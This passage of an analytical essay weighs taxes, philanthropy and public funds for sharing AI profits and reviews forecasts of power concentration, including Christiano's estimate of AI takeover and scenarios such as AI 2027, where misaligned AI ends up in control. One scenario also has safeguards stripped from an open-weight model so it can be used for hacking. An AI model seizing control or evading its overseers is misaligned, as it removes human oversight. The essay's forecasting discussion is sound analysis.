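Most of the gains may reach the public without any scheme to distribute them. If Nordhaus's estimate for past innovations holds for AI, innovators will keep only about $2 of every $100 of benefit. A clinic in Kenya can buy a cheaper model as soon as an American hospital can, without anyone voting to include it. A tax that took half of the $2 would raise $1, but the public would lose more than that if the tax reduced the total benefit by slightly more than 1 per cent.

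A tax on the profits of successful developers can also discourage investment more than people expect. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning $150 billion and otherwise loses everything. The average return is $15 billion, so the project is worth the risk. If the government takes half of any profit, a successful developer keeps $80 billion. The average return falls to $8 billion, less than the amount invested, so a sensible investor would refuse. Even a tax introduced after a developer had succeeded would discourage later investors, who would expect to be taxed the same way.

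Private ownership also spreads decisions among pension funds, customers and thousands of companies. Each chooses separately what to do with its gains, and those who choose badly have less to spend next time. A government that ran the wealth fund, set the taxes and paid the dividend would have far more say over people's lives than most companies do. People who lived on that dividend might be reluctant to criticise whoever set it.

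Public funds are also sometimes run dishonestly. Officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund meant for national development. Founders who give their money away make mistakes too, but they can decide independently, so they don't all have to make the same ones. Some may also fund research that no legislature would.

There's also not much profit to share yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. If large profits do arrive, existing taxes will collect part of them, and legislators can design something better once they know who is making the money.

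### The case for public control

Lower prices don't help people who have no income. If wages collapsed, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, people would depend on what they owned, and most own very little. The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares held by American households. The poorest half of the world owns about 2 per cent of all wealth. An economy could produce far more than today's and still leave people with few assets worse off.

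Profits may also reflect things the owners didn't do. Developers built their models partly on publicly funded research and on text written by billions of people. A company that makes very large profits because chips are scarce, or because it reached a result three months before its rivals, would probably have done the same work for less. Taxing the extra profit needn't stop the work if the tax leaves investors the ordinary return they need.

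Gifts give their recipients no rights. If Anthropic's founders decided to spend their pledged money on space exploration, a displaced office worker in Ohio would have no way to object, whereas she can vote against a legislator who cuts her benefits. Amodei himself doesn't think philanthropy is enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tells billionaires to support a well-designed tax because they will otherwise get a badly designed one.

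Waiting for the profits to appear before creating a public fund could be a mistake if people lose much of their political leverage in the meantime. Millions of people would defend a fund that already paid every citizen, much as Alaskans defend their dividend, while a proposal for a new fund would have to overcome opposition from companies that were by then much richer.

The objection about investment is serious, but a government can design a tax to deal with much of it. In the $10 billion example, suppose the state took half of a winner's profit and also refunded half of a loser's loss. The average return would be

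0.1 × $80 billion + 0.9 × $5 billion = $12.5 billion

and the project would be worth the risk again. Norway taxes oil profits in a similar way. Its marginal rate is 78 per cent, but companies can deduct most of their investment immediately and get much of the tax value of their losses back from the state, and they have kept drilling. An oil field can't leave Norway, though. If only one country taxed AI this way, developers could put their next data centres somewhere else.

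## How likely do forecasters think it is?

The importance of the choice between taxes, gifts and public funds depends partly on how likely it is that a few people or AI systems will otherwise be in charge. Recent estimates of outcomes like this range from about 10 to about 50 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, which vary in who takes control, how completely, by when, and what else has to happen first.

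### Fewer than 25 people

The most direct estimate comes from a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

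Routes led by a president, prime minister or dictator account for more than half of the 23 per cent. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of a company account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because, nonplus argues, a government would notice a domestic company gaining that much power and could step in. That reason is weaker if the government already relies on the company for its defence, as Cotra fears.

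The number combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about narrower questions. As nonplus acknowledges, the ranges around it are wide. Splitting a large guess into smaller ones helps other people find the step they disagree with, but it doesn't add evidence. Someone who thought 10 or 40 per cent was more reasonable could easily defend that figure.

The limit of 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary. Three company boards of seven directors, the size of Anthropic's, would count because they have 21 members in total, but five such boards, with 35 members, wouldn't, even though everyone else might have just as little say. The number of AI systems makes no difference, so three dominant companies that obeyed an elected government wouldn't count.

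Anyone who wants an unconditional probability has to put numbers on the two assumptions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 50 per cent chance that developers solve alignment. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.092

or about 9 per cent. This leaves out every future in which superintelligence arrives and alignment fails, and in some of those the AI systems themselves would be in control.

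### If the AI systems take over

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried about that possibility. In lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

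His estimate and the 23 per cent mostly concern different futures, since one requires alignment to have worked and the other is mainly about what happens if it hasn't. As a rough illustration, suppose AI takes over in half of the futures with superintelligence, and developers solve alignment in the other half. Fewer than 25 people would then control the future in

0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115

or 11.5 per cent of cases, and either AI systems or a tiny group would do so in 61.5 per cent. Neither forecaster has endorsed that total, and most of it comes from a coin flip that assumes nobody slows down.

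An AI takeover would not necessarily leave only a few actors in charge. Christiano expects billions of agents. They would amount to a single dominant actor if they kept a common goal after taking over, but there could be a great many dominant actors if their goals diverged.

Christiano also thinks it could happen very soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel, the podcaster, summarising Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The chance that AI actually overthrows a government in that time should be lower, because the forecast is only about what AI will be able to do.

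### What 272 experts thought

A much larger group has rated a looser version of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three.

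The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and an 11 per cent chance with practical and cost-effective safeguards.

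The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. Individual experts differed by more than that, and Saeri and colleagues report that they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Power centralisation was one of the risks they disagreed about more, because there is no historical record to compare it with.

Power centralisation had an average severity score of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. If they had chosen at random, 12.5 per cent would have included it.

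Experts also thought safeguards would help less with power centralisation than with some other risks. They estimated that safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from reckless competition between developers from about 17 per cent to 7. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. The study barely defined the safeguards, though, so experts who gave the same answer may have imagined very different policies.

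The 18 per cent is hard to compare with other estimates because a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a political disaster such as "authoritarian lock-in". If AI customers around the world overpaid a few suppliers by slightly more than $20 billion a year for five years, their loss would pass the financial threshold but amount to less than 0.02 per cent of world output each year. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting anyone to control the future.

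The panel may also have been unusually pessimistic. Some members nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more concerned than their colleagues. The panel members are specialists with no known record of accurate predictions. In studies of long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) do.

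Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but at least one of them set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. A small group could take over the world without killing nearly that many people, so those forecasts are weak evidence about the likelihood of concentrated power.

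### Guesses and odds

*We're all going to die?*, by the political scientist who writes hegemon, argues that percentages for AI destroying humanity express somebody's confidence, and that treating them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence to calculate from. An insurer, by contrast, can calculate the odds of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. The argument also applies to percentages for a few people taking control.

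Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the routes to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates. It also argues that new risks will probably resemble old ones more than people usually admit. This is good advice, and the 23 per cent estimate holds up better under such scrutiny than most because its routes have some precedents. Autocrats have seized power many times, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Companies have rarely governed anyone, although the East India Company ruled much of India for a century. These precedents give some support to the view that heads of government are a bigger danger than heads of companies, but they can't establish whether the total should be 23 per cent.

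### Two sets of scenarios

Scenario writers describe how events might unfold, which makes it easier to see which assumptions lead to a few dominant actors. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a race between the United States and China in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In September 2025, the project's founder, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029.

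*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. It varies whether using AI to do AI research brings rapid progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

| Scenario and ending | Main assumptions | Who has the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | AI automates its own research, neither country dares to slow down, and alignment fails | Misaligned AI |
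| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Progress is just as fast at first, but the leading company stops to fix alignment and gets its American rivals' computing power | A small committee of officials and executives |
| CFG, Big AI | Computing power decides who leads, and the US moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises | A few companies |
| CFG, Plateau, "A bright winter" | Developers run out of good data, larger models barely improve, and open models remain competitive | Many developers and users, alongside a few large firms that survive the slump |
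| CFG, Plateau, "Decentralised mayhem" | One company makes a breakthrough, and an open-weight developer matches it four months later | Many people at first, then governments and closed developers |

The speed of progress accounts for much of the difference. In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months is a large advantage, so whoever controls the leading project has enormous power. In "A bright winter", the leader can't pull further ahead, and smaller, cheaper models that run on a phone are good enough for most people.

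Open models don't always keep power widely spread. In "Decentralised mayhem", a group removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, and criminals use the result for a wave of automated hacking. The US, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Small businesses under constant attack have to buy protection from closed developers, so the open model ends up creating a captive market for those companies.

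CFG's Plateau scenario already looks wrong about timing. It has progress levelling off by late 2026, but in October METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI 2027* looks closer on speed so far, but that doesn't show which of its endings is more likely. Progress could still level off later.

These scenarios aren't probability estimates. CFG wrote ten endings, but they don't each have a one-in-ten chance, and it chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought. It also built centralisation into some of them, so counting how many end with a few dominant actors would only count its own assumptions. Detail can mislead too, because it makes a story easier to believe but less likely. If a story needs eight things to happen, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17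 per cent.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can do the same calculation with a much simpler story about AGI:

| Step | Chance, if the steps above have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2045 | 75% | 75% |
| Only a few suppliers remain at the frontier | 60% | 45% |
| Those suppliers gain wide influence over the economy and society | 50% | 22.5% |
| Governments, courts and customers fail to keep them in check | 30% | 6.75% |

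The first number comes from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The other three numbers are only illustrations.

The forecast that a few AGI systems will have the most influence requires only the first three steps, so on these numbers its chance is 22.5 per cent. Its closeness to the 23 per cent estimate, which is for a far more extreme outcome, is a coincidence. Adding the fourth step, in which nobody can restrain the suppliers, lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of three if one means influence and the other means unchecked power.

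Fairly small changes have a large effect. If each of the four chances is 10 percentage points higher, the result is

0.85 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.143

or about 14 per cent. If each is 10 points lower, it is

0.65 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.026

or 2.6 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of checks failing is 20, 30 or 40 per cent, yet differences of that size in each step change the answer more than fivefold. The lowest number matters most. Raising the last step from 30 to 40 per cent increases the result by a third, while raising the first from 75 to 85 per cent increases it by less than a seventh.

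The estimate also depends on the deadline. Astral Codex Ten gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034, which would reduce the final result to 4.5 per cent if nothing else changed. It also gives a 50 per cent chance that AI would do half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them. AGI that arrived in 2044 might not have much influence until the 2050s, so a forecast should include a deadline for AGI's influence as well as its arrival.

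The calculation works only if each chance really does take the earlier steps as given. It is tempting to ask the questions separately and multiply the answers, which treats the steps as independent. But they share causes, and the most important is probably how fast AI improves. Suppose that once AGI arrives, progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| Step | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
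|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers remain | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| They gain wide influence | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Checks fail | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All three happen | 36% | 0.6% | 18.3% |

Asking about each step separately gives average probabilities of 60, 50 and 30 per cent, which multiply to a 9 per cent chance that all three happen. The correct figure is 18.3 per cent, because the steps tend to happen together if progress is fast. Learning that few suppliers remained, for example, would be evidence of fast progress, which would make the later steps more likely. Including the 75 per cent chance of AGI brings the final probability to about 14 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the separate averages are used.

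Steps can also make each other less likely. A government may find it easier to watch three companies than three hundred, and voters who notice how influential a few suppliers have become may demand stricter rules. If so, the chance of checks failing should be lower once the first three steps have happened. Forecasters have to decide which effect is stronger with little evidence.

Multiplying also covers only one route. An autocrat who took control through many systems from many developers would skip the second step. If routes like that had a combined chance of 5 per cent and didn't overlap with the first, the total would rise from 6.75 to 11.75 per cent. But adding up routes risks counting the same future twice. For example, an autocracy might overtake the democracies with the help of a company whose chief executive shared power with the ruler, and a forecaster could count that under both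 the ruler and the executive.
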